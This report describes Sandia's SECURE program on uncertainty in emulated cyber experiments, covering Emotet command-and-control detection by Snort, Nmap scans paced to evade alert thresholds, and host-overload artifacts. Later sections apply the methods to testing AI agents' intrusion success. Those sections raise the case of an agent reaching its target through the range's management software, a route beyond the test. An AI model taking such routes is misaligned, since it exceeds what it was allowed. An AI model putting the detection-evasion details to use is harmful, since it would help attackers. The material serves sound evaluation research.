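# Uncertainty Quantification in Sandia's SECURE Cyber Experiments and Its Use for AI Intrusion Tests

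## What the SECURE program was and what it set out to measure

SECURE was a research program at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Its researchers wanted to analyze errors in cybersecurity experiments the way physicists and engineers do for computer simulations. They built copies of computer networks out of virtual machines (software imitations of whole computers), ran attacks on them, and examined how reliable the measurements were, including how soon an alarm sounds, how many machines an attacker finds, and how much electricity a power company fails to deliver. In this kind of analysis, called uncertainty quantification, the analyst carries uncertainty about the inputs through the model and gets a range for the result instead of a single figure.

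Sandia funded SECURE as a Grand Challenge project from its Laboratory Directed Research and Development budget, which supports research the laboratory chooses itself. The program was under way by December 2018, when the team gave a talk at Texas A&M University, the earliest listed in its final report, *Science and Engineering of Cybersecurity by Uncertainty quantification and Rigorous Experimentation (SECURE)* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021). Sandia prepared a presentation for a meeting of the program's external advisory board in Albuquerque on 5 March 2019 (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019). The team presented its closing results to the board in late August 2021, and the final report followed in September.

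Ali Pinar is listed as the principal investigator throughout the record. Zach Benz was the first program manager and Derek Hart the last. The advisory board had nine members, including Terry Benzel and Stephen Schwab, who had published on an earlier security testbed called DETER. At the board's prompting, the team wrote a public handbook and reorganized its presentations around joint studies, because the links between its lines of research had not been clear. Outside Sandia, researchers at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and Rutgers University worked on the optimization problems, a group at the Georgia Institute of Technology worked on generating realistic network traffic, and Texas A&M supplied network layouts for a synthetic power grid and reran one of Sandia's experiments on its own equipment. The University of California at Davis was also a partner.

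### The nuclear stockpile as a precedent

Pinar and his colleagues took their method from Sandia's main business, nuclear weapons. The laboratory helps judge whether American weapons remain ready for use, relying on computation instead of test explosions. This is defensible only if the people running the codes can show that the codes solve their equations correctly, that the equations describe the real device well enough, and that the remaining uncertainty has a known size. The SECURE team asked whether a power company or a ministry could rely on computed evidence about a network in the same way. Trials on a live network are expensive and disruptive, where they are possible at all, and they show little about what would happen under a different attack or defence.

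The federal government's 2016 plan for cybersecurity research, which Pinar and colleagues quote, described most security techniques as "often not validated as mathematically and empirically sound". Pinar (2020) asked in *Rigorous Cyber Experimentation* what return an organization gets on its cybersecurity spending, a question that can only be answered with opinion unless attack outcomes are measured.

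The analogy has limits, which the team named from the start. A physics code solves known equations, but no closed-form equation describes an office network with an intruder in it, so the usual check of refining the calculation until the answer stops changing cannot be applied. The outputs are also discrete, such as the number of open machines a scan finds, while many standard tools of uncertainty quantification assume a quantity that varies smoothly with the inputs. The behaviour is extremely nonlinear as well. In one of the program's two main scenarios, four replies of a certain kind within a minute produce no alert, but a fifth triggers one. Pinar added that the literature was rich for problems with a few continuous inputs, while his team's problems were discrete and had many inputs.

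To deal with this, the program had three parts, which Pinar (2021) lists with their staff in *Rigorous Cyber Experimentation for Science of Security*. Thomas Tarman and the emulation team built the virtual networks with tools and methods that Sandia calls Emulytics. Laura Swiler and the uncertainty team worked out how to describe uncertain inputs and get reliable statistics from few runs. Jared Gearhart and the optimization team studied worst cases using adversarial optimization, in which an attacker picks the targets whose loss will do the most harm, knowing that the power grid's operator will then reroute electricity to limit the damage. The teams planned to work in a loop. Emulated experiments would supply data, the uncertainty team would use the data to build fast approximate models, the optimization team would search those models for good defences, and the emulation team would then test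 the defences.

*Rigorous processes for cybersecurity experimentation* (Tarman, 2019) described a small first example, an attack in which someone sends requests to a name server, which translates web addresses into numbers, so that its much larger replies flood a third party. The attacker's request rate was the uncertain input. The team varied the server's processors, memory, link capacity and logging, and measured the load on the server and the traffic that reached the victim. This was an ordinary designed experiment, but Tarman also asked whether the approach would scale, whether one can still sample sensibly when the number of settings becomes very large, and how to make a convincing case that a large emulated network behaves like a real one.

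### Kinds of model, and the ways a result can be wrong

The word "model" is used for very different things in this field. The program's handbook, *Science & Engineering of Cyber Security by Uncertainty Quantification and Rigorous Experimentation* (Pinar, Tarman and colleagues, 2021), defines four kinds that matter here.

| Kind of model | What stands in for the machines | What runs on them | Speed | Example in SECURE |
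|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | Representative real hardware | Real software | Real time | Unvirtualized computers in a Sandia cluster |
| Emulation | Virtual machines or containers, joined by virtual networks | Real software | Real time | Networks under minimega |
| Simulation | Abstract objects in a program | Abstract imitations of software | Can be faster than real time | A port scan in the network simulator ns-3 |
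| Mathematical | Nothing | Formulas | Fastest, on a desktop computer | Equations for the number of alerts over time |

A testbed is the hardware and software that runs any of these. For most experiments, the SECURE testbed was minimega, Sandia's open-source tool for launching and managing virtual machines. A second program, Scorch, started each run and collected its output. A related Sandia system, SCEPTRE, connects emulated control equipment to a simulated power grid.

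Emulation was at the centre of the program because it runs the actual intrusion detector and scanning tool, with their quirks and timing. But the software runs in real time, so a minute of network activity takes a minute to emulate, plus setup time. The team therefore also wrote simulations and formulas for the same events.

The team also adopted two kinds of check from the physics codes, verification and validation. Verification means checking that a model runs as intended. For a physics code, this mostly means checking that the program solves its equations correctly. For an emulated network, Pinar rephrased it as checking that the virtual machines operate in an environment with proper realism. One such check is to run an experiment alone on a computer with spare capacity, then run it again alongside many copies of itself, and see whether the result changes. Validation means checking that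 the model is close enough to reality, or to a better model, for its intended use. The team did this by comparing the ports found in a minimega network, second by second, with those found at Texas A&M on a testbed that included four physical control devices.

The phrase "or to a better model" matters for interpreting SECURE's claims. The researchers validated their formulas against their emulations, and in the handbook they use Sandia's emulated results as the benchmark for another emulator's. Such agreement is useful, but it doesn't show how much the formulas or emulations differ from an actual utility's network.

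Even with both checks in place, an estimate from an emulated network can be off for four separate reasons.

Run-to-run variability is the difference in results between replicates, which are runs with identical settings. Results can differ because processes start in a slightly different order or the host computer is in a different state. An intrusion detector might issue three alerts in the first five seconds of one run and a different number in the next. Researchers can measure this variability by repeating the run and reporting the spread, if they have time for enough repeats.

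Input uncertainty would remain even if every replicate agreed, because the experimenters have to choose the settings and may not know the right values. For example, the team needed to know how often a harmless packet (the unit in which networks carry data) happens to contain a pattern that looks like malware. It found no published figure, so it used its own judgement and let the share range from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000.

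An emulation artifact is a change in the result that the emulator or its host causes. The SECURE team deliberately provoked such artifacts by launching many namespaces, which are isolated copies of an experiment, on one physical computer. In the scanning scenario, once the host was overloaded, the alerts came later on average and their times varied more, although the emulated network had not changed.

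Model-form error is the error that remains when the emulator works exactly as designed, because the model leaves something out. SECURE's emulation of malware traffic contains no security staff. Pinar and colleagues acknowledge that a person normally has to recognize what a group of alerts means before it counts as a detection, and they assumed that administrators would do so once there were enough alerts. A real night shift might take longer, and running more replicates would not reveal that delay.

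### The power-grid attack and the two steps under study

To connect the three parts, the team chose a single scenario, an attack on an electricity company. Its early stages follow the methods of APT-3, a hacking group in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker techniques. Its last stage uses CRASHOVERRIDE, the malware that attackers presumably used against Ukraine's power system in 2016.

The attack scenario begins in the company's office network, where an employee opens a link in an email and malware installs itself. The malware connects to a server on the internet from which the attackers send it orders, an arrangement called command and control. The attackers then move to an engineering workstation in the control centre and scan the network that supervises the grid for remote terminal units, the field devices that let operators switch equipment in a distant substation. They run CRASHOVERRIDE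 on the vulnerable ones. The researchers measured the harm as load lost, the demand for electricity that the grid fails to serve, on a synthetic grid of 2,000 nodes laid out to resemble the one in Texas.

The SECURE team divided the attacker's route, up to the point where the attacker is ready to strike, into nine states. For most states, they took the chances of success from MITRE's evaluations of security products, the literature or expert judgement. They ran experiments on two steps, the command-and-control channel and the scan for field devices, and these experiments supply most of the program's evidence on error.

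The command-and-control experiment uses Emotet, malware that first appeared in 2014 as a program for stealing banking details and has since infected more than a million computers. The defender is Snort, an open-source intrusion detector that inspects packets one at a time and issues an alert when a packet's contents match one of its rules. The emulated office has ten workstations, zero to ten of which may be infected. All their traffic passes through one router and one switch, where Snort can inspect it.

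Each infected machine sends between 4 and 10 malicious packets a second, and only a tenth to a fifth of those contain the signature that Snort looks for. Each machine also produces between 5 and 100 harmless packets a second, a few of which match the signature by accident and cause false alarms. When more traffic arrives than Snort can process, packets pass through uninspected, and malicious ones reach their destination without an alert. The experiment is run to estimate the number of alerts by a given second (the quantity of interest), with true and false alerts counted separately.

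The emulation runs the real Snort program but simplifies the malware and the workstations. A script imitates the packet structure and timing of the 2018 and 2019 variant of Emotet without running the malware itself, and a single device generates the combined traffic of ten workstations. A full copy of the experiment therefore needs only four virtual machines. This simplification seems reasonable for studying how Snort handles mixed traffic, but the set-up would be poor for testing whether the malware can spread between workstations.

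**Scanning and detection.** By this stage the attacker sits on the engineering workstation and does not know which network addresses belong to vulnerable field devices. To find out, the team had it run Nmap, a free and very widely used scanning tool, against 24 hosts spread over eight substations. Nmap sends each host a request to open a connection on a particular port, which is a numbered entrance for one kind of service, and the reply tells it which of three conditions the host is in:

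- Four hosts are open. They accept the connection, so the attacker learns that a vulnerable service is listening.
- Eight are closed. They answer with a reset, a refusal that still reveals that a machine exists at that address.
- Twelve are filtered. They do not answer at all.

Snort monitors all traffic between the control centre and the substations. It detects scans with a module that counts resets and raises an alert when it counts five or more within 60 seconds. Open and filtered hosts add nothing to the count, so the scan sets off an alert only if at least five of the eight closed hosts reply with resets within 60 seconds.

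The attacker therefore has to choose how fast to scan. Nmap lets its user set how many hosts to probe at a time and how long to wait between probes. A fast scan finds the vulnerable devices sooner but risks detection, while a slow scan is meant to stay under five resets a minute but delays the attack. The team ran both and also varied two sources of randomness: whether Nmap scans the hosts in a fixed or shuffled order, and whether the network randomly drops some packets. It recorded how many ports Nmap had found at each second and when the first alert came. Each copy of the experiment needs 27 virtual machines, one for each of the 24 hosts and one each for the scanner, the router and the detector, so it puts a much greater load on the computer running it than the other scenario does.

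Tests of an AI agent on a cyber range, a contained network for attack and defence exercises, are subject to the same sources of error. The range is usually an emulated network, and the quantity of interest is the share of attempts in which the agent gets in. That share can shift because of chance in a small number of runs, a guessed setting, an overloaded host or a missing defender. An agent also adds variation between runs because it chooses its own next step, whereas Nmap carries out the scan it was configured for.

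### After September 2021

The team planned to continue its work after the grant ended. In *SECURE Overview*, the slides for the last advisory board meeting, Pinar (2021) announced an institute called SCIRE. The slides and the final report expand the acronym differently. The institute was meant to keep the team together, connect basic with applied research, host a version of the handbook, and make the case for rigorous cyber experiments to national security agencies. A first workshop, in partnership with the University of California at Davis, was scheduled for 9 and 10 November 2021.

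Finding money to continue SECURE after its internal grant was difficult. The board had had the question on its agenda since October 2019 (Pinar and Benz, 2019, *SECURE Overview*). Two years later, Hart reported that Sandia had funded one of three follow-on proposals. A Department of Defense project had turned to SECURE's methods, but its sponsor was more interested in a quick win than in a lasting capability. Another project had a small amount of initial funding, but its advocate had retired. The Department of Homeland Security was paying for some continued work, with less money and a smaller scope than the team had expected. Three staff members, including a key contributor, had left in the middle of the final year. Hart also thought that much of the government's attention was on basic security hygiene, and less was on how to measure a system's security.

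The same slides acknowledge the limits of the science in some places but not in others. In one place Pinar claims that "All experiments are verified; all models are validated". Elsewhere the team calls its verification of the command-and-control scenario inconclusive and says it had "just scratched the surface" of verification in general. The second description is a more accurate account of what the program had achieved. Pinar himself listed the verification of computer experiments among the tasks that turned out much harder than expected, and he said that scalability remained a challenge.

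SECURE also had a smaller companion project at Sandia called FORCE. In *Foundations of Rigorous Cyber Experimentation*, Stickland, Li and colleagues used a different emulation tool, Firewheel, to study how uncertainty in network conditions carries over to the main results.

By September 2026, Sandia National Laboratories' web page on its emulation work, *Emulytics*, no longer mentioned SECURE or SCIRE. It still presented emulation, mathematical modelling and data analysis as the route to quantitative knowledge about complex systems, and still listed minimega and SCEPTRE among the tools. A broader Sandia page, *Cutting Edge Cyber Research*, described quantitative approaches to "validating, optimizing, and defending" cyber systems as a continuing line of research, which is close to what Pinar's team set out to do.

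## Stating the question and choosing which inputs to vary

SECURE's final report condenses the program's experience into a workflow of seven steps, which Pinar and colleagues recommend to anyone who runs cyber experiments:

1. State the question.
2. Decide which kind of model can answer it, given the realism, network size and number of runs it calls for.
3. Build the model.
4. Validate it against a more faithful model or an independent one.
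5. Define the experiment and run it.
6. Analyze the results.
7. Document everything, including the raw data, so that others can repeat the study.

If the results differ from the benchmark by orders of magnitude, the analyst returns to step three of the workflow. This tolerance is loose, since an estimate wrong by a factor of five would pass. Steps one and five determine what the final number means, and careful work in the other steps cannot repair a mistake in either.

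### A question that names its statistic

Pinar and colleagues give an example of a bad question: "Will our intrusion detection software work efficiently?" In their better version, an attacker scans the network with a given configuration of Nmap, and the question is how many alerts the detector will raise in 60 seconds. This version specifies the attacker's tool, its settings, the output and the time allowed.

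The experimenter should also name the statistic, which could be the average number of alerts, the probability of more than ten, or the whole distribution. The choice can change the answer. Suppose two detectors both average eight alerts a minute. One always raises between six and ten, while the other raises none in half of the minutes and sixteen in the rest. If the security staff react only to more than ten alerts in a minute, they will react to the second detector in half of the minutes and never to the first.

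The command-and-control study, which used Snort to detect Emotet traffic, did not fully meet this standard. The team wanted to know how long it takes to detect the channel, how background traffic affects detection, and which factors matter most for the detector's performance. But it counted alerts without defining how many would count as a detection. The counts are quite informative about background traffic and the factors that matter, but they can't show how long detection takes without that threshold.

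### Giving each input a range

In step five, the experimenter lists the inputs that will vary and gives each a probability distribution. For the command-and-control study, the team fixed the number of workstations at ten and processors at eight, and treated twelve other inputs as uncertain. Some had a uniform distribution, in which every value in the range is equally likely. Others, such as Snort's capacity, could take only a few values.

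Two inputs with very wide ranges got a log-uniform distribution, which makes intervals equally likely if their upper and lower ends have the same ratio. Each workstation's harmless traffic ranged from 5 to 100 packets a second, so it was as likely to fall between 5 and 22 as between 22 and 100. Under a uniform distribution over the same range, the halfway point would be about 52, and a typical network would have more harmless traffic.

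The ranges came from sources of very different quality. The team had a measured average of 95 percent for the share of malware signatures that Snort catches, based on recorded and simulated Emotet traffic, and widened it to a range of 90 to 99 percent. It relied on judgement for the rate at which an overloaded Snort drops packets, and allowed the calculated figure to be off by 10 percent either way.

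The upper limit on harmless traffic was the most the traffic generator could produce, about 2,000 packets a second. The team calculated this as 100 packets from each of 20 machines, although the study has only ten. They said this load is comparable to the congested conditions in other evaluations of intrusion detectors, but it is not based on traffic from any particular office.

Swiler, Stickland and Tarman's *Design of Experiments for Cyber Experimentation* describes two kinds of study that are easy to confuse. Uncertainty quantification deals with inputs whose values are unknown and needs a probability distribution for each one. The older tradition of designed experiments, which grew out of fields such as agriculture, compares settings the analyst chooses, such as plots with and without fertilizer, and needs no distributions.

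The twelve inputs in the command-and-control study include some that a company chooses, such as how much capacity to give Snort, and some that it doesn't, such as how often a harmless packet resembles malware. Each company has only one Snort capacity, so an average over four equally likely capacities doesn't describe any actual company. For inputs that a company chooses, a separate result for each setting would be more useful to the people who buy the equipment.

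### Choosing the runs

After setting the ranges, the experimenter chooses which combinations of settings to run. When Swiler and her coauthors wrote, experimenters on cyber testbeds commonly either ran one experiment once or a few times, or ran every combination on a grid.

The grid is called a full factorial design. Swiler and colleagues used one for the name-server attack mentioned earlier, in which a server's large replies flood a victim. They held the attack at 100,000 packets a second and varied the server's link capacity (three values), number of processor cores (five), memory (four), and logging (on or off). The 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 runs took 12 hours.

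The team could clearly separate the effects of the inputs. Memory made no difference to the server's load or to the traffic that reached the victim, so there was no reason to add more. Logging reduced both. Extra cores reduced the server's load but also let it send more traffic to the victim. In a follow-up search for good compromises, a one-core server ran at full load and sent the victim about 5,500 packets a second, while a 32-core server ran at 12 percent load and sent about 25,900.

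The number of runs in a full factorial design grows quickly with the number of inputs. Each run of the command-and-control emulation took about 162 seconds. Testing every combination of its twelve uncertain inputs at three levels each would require 531,441 runs, which would take more than two and a half years. In the final report, Pinar and colleagues recommend the design only for up to five inputs with two or three levels each.

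A fractional factorial design saves runs by testing only a chosen subset of the grid. The analyst can still estimate the effect of each input on its own, but learns less about how inputs interact. This would have mattered for the name server, where the interaction between cores and logging had a statistically significant effect on the load.

For inputs that vary continuously, the workflow recommends sampling. Monte Carlo sampling draws each setting at random from its distribution. It handles jumps and thresholds but converges slowly. *Uncertainty Quantification in Cyber Emulation* (Swiler, Geraci and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the slow convergence by estimating pi from the share of random points in a square that land inside a quarter circle. Using ten times as many points reduces the typical error only about threefold, from about 0.16 with 100 points to about 0.05 with 1,000.

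Latin hypercube sampling spreads the same number of runs more evenly than purely random sampling, which could miss part of an input's range, such as the heaviest traffic. For 120 runs, the computer divides each input's range into 120 slices of equal probability and draws one value from each, so the values cover the whole range. It then shuffles each input's values before combining them across inputs.

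Pinar and colleagues advise at least ten samples for each input that varies, which means at least 120 samples for twelve inputs and 50 for five. They used fewer in the later, more detailed part of the command-and-control study, where they varied five inputs and ran 40 combinations ten times each. Those 400 runs already took 18 hours.

The rule is meant to cover the input space, and it doesn't guarantee that the sample will contain rare outcomes. If one combination in a hundred leads to a missed attack, there is a 30 percent chance that 120 random samples will include none of them. How many times to repeat each combination is a separate decision that depends on how much the results vary from run to run.

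### Screening twelve inputs for the ones that matter

Twelve inputs were too many for a detailed study on the emulator, so the team first ran a sensitivity analysis, which ranks inputs by how much each contributes to the variance of the output. The team used polynomial chaos expansion, in which the analyst runs the model at many random settings, fits a polynomial that predicts the output from the inputs, and calculates each input's share of the variance from the polynomial's coefficients.

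That last step works because of how the polynomial is built. Its terms are chosen so that the product of any two different terms averages to zero over the inputs' distributions. The variance of the output is then just the sum of the squared coefficients, leaving out the constant. Suppose a fit gives

output = 10 + 3a + b + ab,

where a and b are independent inputs, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. The variance is 9 + 1 + 1 = 11. Input a alone accounts for 9/11, or 0.82. Input b alone accounts for 0.09, and the remaining 0.09 belongs to the two acting together. The share that an input has on its own is called its main effect.

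Standard versions of the method assume that inputs vary continuously, but many network inputs are discrete. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncertainty Quantification*, a web page on this research, gives the number of infected nodes, the processors per node and the nominal bandwidth as examples. The SECURE researchers used polynomials built for discrete inputs and implemented them in PyApprox, Sandia's open-source package. According to the final report, five of the twelve inputs were discrete, though its list of inputs gives discrete distributions to only four.

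The team fitted a polynomial of degree three. With twelve inputs, a complete polynomial of that degree has 455 coefficients, so an ordinary fit needs runs at 455 or more input settings. On the emulator, that would take more than 20 hours with one run per setting and more than eight days with ten. The team therefore screened the inputs on a set of formulas for the same events, which took about a hundredth of a second per setting. The resulting ranking applies to the formulas and omits any input that matters in the emulator but does not appear in them.

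Pinar and colleagues report the main effects on two outputs, the total number of alerts and the number of false alerts, both at the fifth second. Five of the twelve inputs had no visible effect on either. These are the other seven:

| Input | Share of variance in total alerts | Share of variance in false alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Number of infected workstations | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Malicious packets per infected workstation | 0.05 | 0.00 |
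| Fraction of malicious packets with the Emotet signature | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Harmless packets per workstation | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Fraction of harmless packets with the signature | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Snort's capacity | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Processors busy with other programs | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The 0.87 isn't surprising, because the number of infected workstations ranged from zero to ten, and when none are infected, any Snort alert is a false alarm.

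For false alerts, the inputs' individual shares add up to only 0.72. The rest comes from inputs acting together, because the expected number of false alerts is roughly the harmless traffic multiplied by the fraction that carries the signature. Calculating the shares for that product over the team's ranges gives 0.47 for the fraction, 0.23 for the traffic and 0.31 for the two together. The fitted polynomial gave similar results, so the method seems to have worked as intended.

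Snort's capacity has a share of only 0.01, even though overload was one of the study's main concerns. The share is small mostly because of the ranges chosen for the inputs. At 200 bytes a packet, the busiest network in those ranges produces about 220,000 bytes a second, and two of the four possible capacities are more than twice that. Snort therefore seldom falls behind, at least if other programs leave it enough processor time. The share could be very different for a utility with more traffic.

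### The shares depend on the ranges

An input's main effect is its share of the output variance, which depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Widening one input's range increases its share and reduces the other inputs' shares. If the analyst is unsure of the ranges, the ranking of the inputs is uncertain too.

SECURE's own study contains a good example. After the screening, the team moved to the emulator with five inputs, and several of the ranges changed. For the screening, the whole-network figures in this comparison come from multiplying the per-workstation ranges by the number of workstations:

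| Input | Range in the screening | Range in the detailed study |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless packets a second, whole network | 50 to 1,000 | 100 to 3,000 |
| Malicious packets a second, whole network | 0 to 100 | 10 to 20 |
| Fraction of malicious packets with the signature | 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.01 to 0.025 |
| Fraction of harmless packets with the signature | 0.00001 to 0.001 | 0.00001 to 0.0008 |

The two ranges for the malware's signature do not overlap. The number of infected workstations, which dominated the screening, is no longer a separate input and is represented only by malicious traffic that varies by a factor of two. The fifth input, the memory given to Snort, was not among the twelve the team screened.

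A rough calculation shows how much the choice of input ranges matters. It ignores the packets that Snort drops and takes the alert rate as malicious traffic times its signature fraction, plus harmless traffic times its own signature fraction. With this formula, the two inputs that describe harmless traffic account for less than 1 percent of the variance in total alerts under the screening's ranges, but about 90 percent under the detailed study's ranges.

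The screening covered both total alerts and false alerts. The two harmless-traffic inputs stood out in the false-alert results, and the team kept both. The conclusion that infected machines dominate and harmless traffic hardly matters would have been badly wrong for the next experiment in the same study.

Another weakness of the method is that a low-degree polynomial is accurate only if the output changes smoothly with the inputs. Swiler and colleagues note that network behaviour can jump, for example when a packet becomes too large and has to be split, and can include rare events that depend on exact timing. Snort's scan detector has such a jump at its threshold of five resets a minute. A smooth curve fitted through this step will blur it, so the shares will be less reliable there than in the command-and-control study, where alerts accumulate gradually.

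### What FORCE found about uncertain network conditions

The experimenter also has to list the right inputs, and a sensitivity analysis doesn't help with any that are missing. For example, in FORCE, SECURE's companion project, the team's first list was wrong.

Stickland and colleagues studied the Invisible Internet Project, or I2P, a network that hides who is communicating with whom by passing encrypted messages through a chain of participants' computers, called routers. They wanted to replicate an attack that Christoph Egger and colleagues published in 2013 in *Practical Attacks against the I2P Network*. About every ten minutes, each router stores its contact details on one of a small group of database nodes. At the time of the original attack, the router then sent an anonymous request to check that they had been stored. An attacker who ran database nodes could try to match that request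 to the router that had openly stored its details shortly before.

The quantity of interest was the confirmed hit rate, the probability of making such a match. Egger's group had measured 0.52 on the live network. They used this figure to calculate how confidently an attacker could identify a user, so an error in it would also affect that result. For example, if each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.52, an attacker has an 89 percent chance of at least one match in three attempts. If the true rate is 0.40, the chance is 78 percent.

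The team rebuilt the network in Firewheel at sizes from 150 to 10,000 nodes, one to three orders of magnitude larger than SECURE's. Newer versions of the I2P software skip the checking request by default, so the team switched it back on.

The team first had to fix the network layout, because the model they inherited produced a different one at each launch, even with identical settings. Their first replacement always produced the same layout, and each larger network contained the smaller ones exactly, which they thought too rigid to show any effect of layout. In their final version, networks of the same size always have the same layout, but networks of different sizes have different ones. This makes runs repeatable, but size and layout change together. The team compared all three versions across a range of sizes and found that their mean hit rates stayed close to one another, which makes it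 less likely that layout explains the differences between network sizes.

The team first varied the settings of individual routers within targeted groups: bandwidth, the share of bandwidth given to I2P, processor cores, memory, and the number and length of encrypted tunnels. None of these reliably predicted a change in a router's hit rate. Stickland and colleagues call their original assumption naive and attribute it to not yet understanding how the I2P software worked.

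They then varied properties of the whole network, including the number of routers, the distribution of bandwidth (derived from measurements of the real network), the percentage of routers sharing files, and the size of those files. A few of these properties did change the results. The number of routers, for example, affected both the mean hit rate and how widely it varied. With the inputs that mattered, the team could correlate settings with the mean hit rate, fit a regression, and extrapolate to larger networks, with separate predictions for normal file sharing and for none.

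If the project had stopped after its first list, it could have accurately reported that the hit rate was insensitive to everything it tried, but that would have misled readers into thinking 0.52 was a stable property of the attack.

The analysts also treated their own choices as inputs. A match counts only if the request that checks a router's details comes within a set time window after the router stores them, and the team recalculated the hit rate with windows of 18 to 27 seconds and 20 to 27 seconds. The emulated network is the same in both calculations, so any difference in the hit rate comes from the scoring rule.

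Larger networks also limited the choice of designs. One structured design the team gave as an example would need 57 runs, but emulations with thousands of routers could last several days each, so running them one after another could take months. Researchers who want to repeat the work can get the model's code from *firewheel repo i2p* on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, but licensing restrictions kept the developers from including the binary files it needs.

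### Setting up a test of an AI intruder

An AI agent's success rate on a cyber range means little without a precise definition of success. "Can the agent break into a power company?" is too vague, as is asking whether a detector works efficiently. A usable question might be how often the agent, starting from one infected office computer and with no human help, gets administrator access to the engineering workstation within eight hours.

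Experimenters need to decide before the first run how to count ambiguous outcomes. An agent might reach the workstation through the software that manages the range, a route that no real company would have. It might succeed after setting off an alarm that would have led a real defender to disconnect it. A virtual machine might crash halfway through a run. Experimenters could count each of these as a success, a failure or an invalid run, and if they decide after seeing the results, they can shift the success rate in either direction. A sensible precaution is to publish the rule and also calculate the rate under the main alternative, as the FORCE team did with its time windows.

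The inputs then fall into the two groups described earlier. Settings that the tester picks need separate results for each value, while inputs that describe the world in which the attack would happen need a distribution of values.

| Input | Why it may change the success rate | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Versions differ in skill | Report each version separately |
| Agent software, which lets the model run commands and keep notes | Poor tools can hide what a model can do | Report separately, including the best available |
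| Token and time budget | More attempts and longer plans become possible | Record progress throughout each run |
| Hints | They can remove the hardest step | Report with and without |
| Network layout | Some layouts have shorter routes to the target | Sample from a stated set of layouts |
| Defenders | They can interrupt an attack that would otherwise succeed | Report with and without |

Varying the time budget takes fewer runs than varying the other inputs. If the testers record when the agent reaches each stage, a single eight-hour run also shows what would have happened with a limit of two or four hours. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, because an agent told that it has two hours may take more risks.

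Trying all six inputs at two levels each takes 64 runs, or 21 days at eight hours a run if the runs go one after another. The budget's effect can be read from the run records, so the budget doesn't need to be varied, which halves the total. SECURE's rule of ten samples per input would suggest 60 runs for six inputs, but that is probably too few here because each run gives only a yes or a no. With hints as a two-level input, 30 of the 60 runs would have hints and 30 would not. A gap as large as 18 successes with hints and 12 without would arise by chance fairly often, even if hints had no effect.

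Polynomial screening suits this problem badly. Model versions and agent programs are categories with no natural order, so a curve fitted through them would have no meaning, and comparing the groups directly is simpler. If the agent fails in all 60 runs, the results have no variance to divide among the inputs, even though some settings may have brought it much closer to the target than others. Recording how far the agent got in each run would capture those differences.

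The Sandia studies can't show which of these inputs will matter most, because their scripted attackers could not change plans in response to a hint or a defender. Testers will have to measure the effects themselves, and their results, too, will depend on the ranges they choose. A test that compares budgets of one and two hours will probably show a much smaller effect of budget than one that compares one hour and a hundred, even with the same agent on the same network. Testers who report that an input matters little should therefore also report the range over which they varied it.

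## Checking whether the emulator distorts the result

Running ten copies at a time on the same computer would have cut SECURE's 18 hours of command-and-control runs to under two hours, as long as the copies didn't slow each other down. *Verification of Cyber Emulation Experiments Through Virtual Machine and Host Metrics* (Thorpe, Swiler and colleagues, 2022) describes how the SECURE team tested whether they did.

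### What a crowded host does to an experiment

The virtual machines on a host take turns using its processors. If more of them have work to do than there are processors, some have to wait. The emulated network runs in real time, so packets can keep arriving for a waiting machine, and they collect in a buffer. When the buffer is full, the host drops any further packets, and the sender needs more time to detect the loss and send them again.

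In the scanning scenario, Nmap then sends its probes late, the closed hosts answer late, and Snort inspects the answers late. Any delay before the fifth reset postpones the alert. If the resets are so spread out that no 60-second window contains five, Snort raises no alert.

Overload is sometimes part of what an experiment studies. The command-and-control study was meant to show how Snort handles more traffic than it can process, which can also happen on a company's own equipment. Dropped packets are an emulation artifact only if the cause lies outside the emulated network, such as a neighbouring copy using up the processors. Snort's output looks the same in both cases, so the analyst also needs measurements from the host.

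### Signs of strain

Thorpe and colleagues call these measurements telemetry. They combined each metric with a limit it should not cross and called the pair an indicator. The table gives the limits they chose for the two scenarios.

| Metric | What it measures | Limit for scanning | Limit for command and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen cycles | Time a virtual machine spent waiting for a host processor | None allowed | At most 1 |
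| System load | Processes running on the host, averaged over a minute | Under 64 | At most 14 |
| Throughput | Bytes of connection traffic a second, averaged over the run | At least 250 KB | Too few runs had data |
| Interrupts | How often per second something breaks into the system's work | Not tried | At most 2,250 |

Pinar and colleagues also list context switches in the handbook. A context switch is when a processor stops running one process to run another. Each switch takes a little time, so a host with too many active processes spends more of its time switching. The published indicators don't use this metric.

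Stolen cycles come closest to separating an artifact from a real overload, because they count only the time that the host withheld from a virtual machine. System load is averaged over a minute, while the experiments last seconds, so a limit equal to the number of processors can miss an overload. If a quiet host suddenly has 100 processes running, the usual Linux one-minute average is only about 15 after ten seconds.

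Taking measurements also uses the host's resources. Thorpe and colleagues cite a study by Jia and colleagues in which polling every 0.001 to 0.1 seconds changed the performance of a host with hundreds of virtual machines. The SECURE team polled the host every ten seconds and the virtual machines every one to five seconds, and saw no sign that this affected the results.

### The stress test on the scanning scenario

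The team overloaded the host on purpose to see when the quantity of interest, the time until Snort's first alert, started to change. Before doing so, they switched off the scenario's two built-in sources of randomness, the shuffled scan order and the dropped packets.

The team then ran the experiment in 1, 2, 4, 5, 10, 20, 33 and 50 namespaces at once on one host with 64 logical processors. It adjusted the number of rounds so that each setting produced about 400 runs, from 400 rounds of a single namespace to 8 rounds of 50. Of the 3,196 total runs, 3,038 had usable data.

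Each namespace runs 27 virtual machines, so four namespaces put 108 machines on the 64 processors. The results still stayed close to the single-namespace case up to ten namespaces, or 270 machines, presumably because most of the machines only answer an occasional probe. At 20, 33 and 50 namespaces, the average alert came later and the alert times were more spread out, with a longer tail of very late alerts. The largest safe number of namespaces for this experiment on this host is therefore between 10 and 19.

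To decide whether two settings differ, the team used Tukey's multiple comparison test. Eight settings make 28 pairs. An analyst who tested each pair separately at the usual 5 percent level would find at least one apparent difference about half the time, even if crowding had no effect. Tukey's test corrects for this. For each pair, the analyst calculates

q = |m₁ − m₂| / (s / √n)

where m₁ and m₂ are the two average alert times, s is the typical spread of alert times within a setting, and n is the number of runs per setting. The analyst then compares q with the largest value that chance would produce among all 28 pairs if every setting had the same true average. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large somewhere among the pairs. At 20, 33 and 50 namespaces the p-values against the single-namespace case were small enough to rule out chance as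 a likely explanation.

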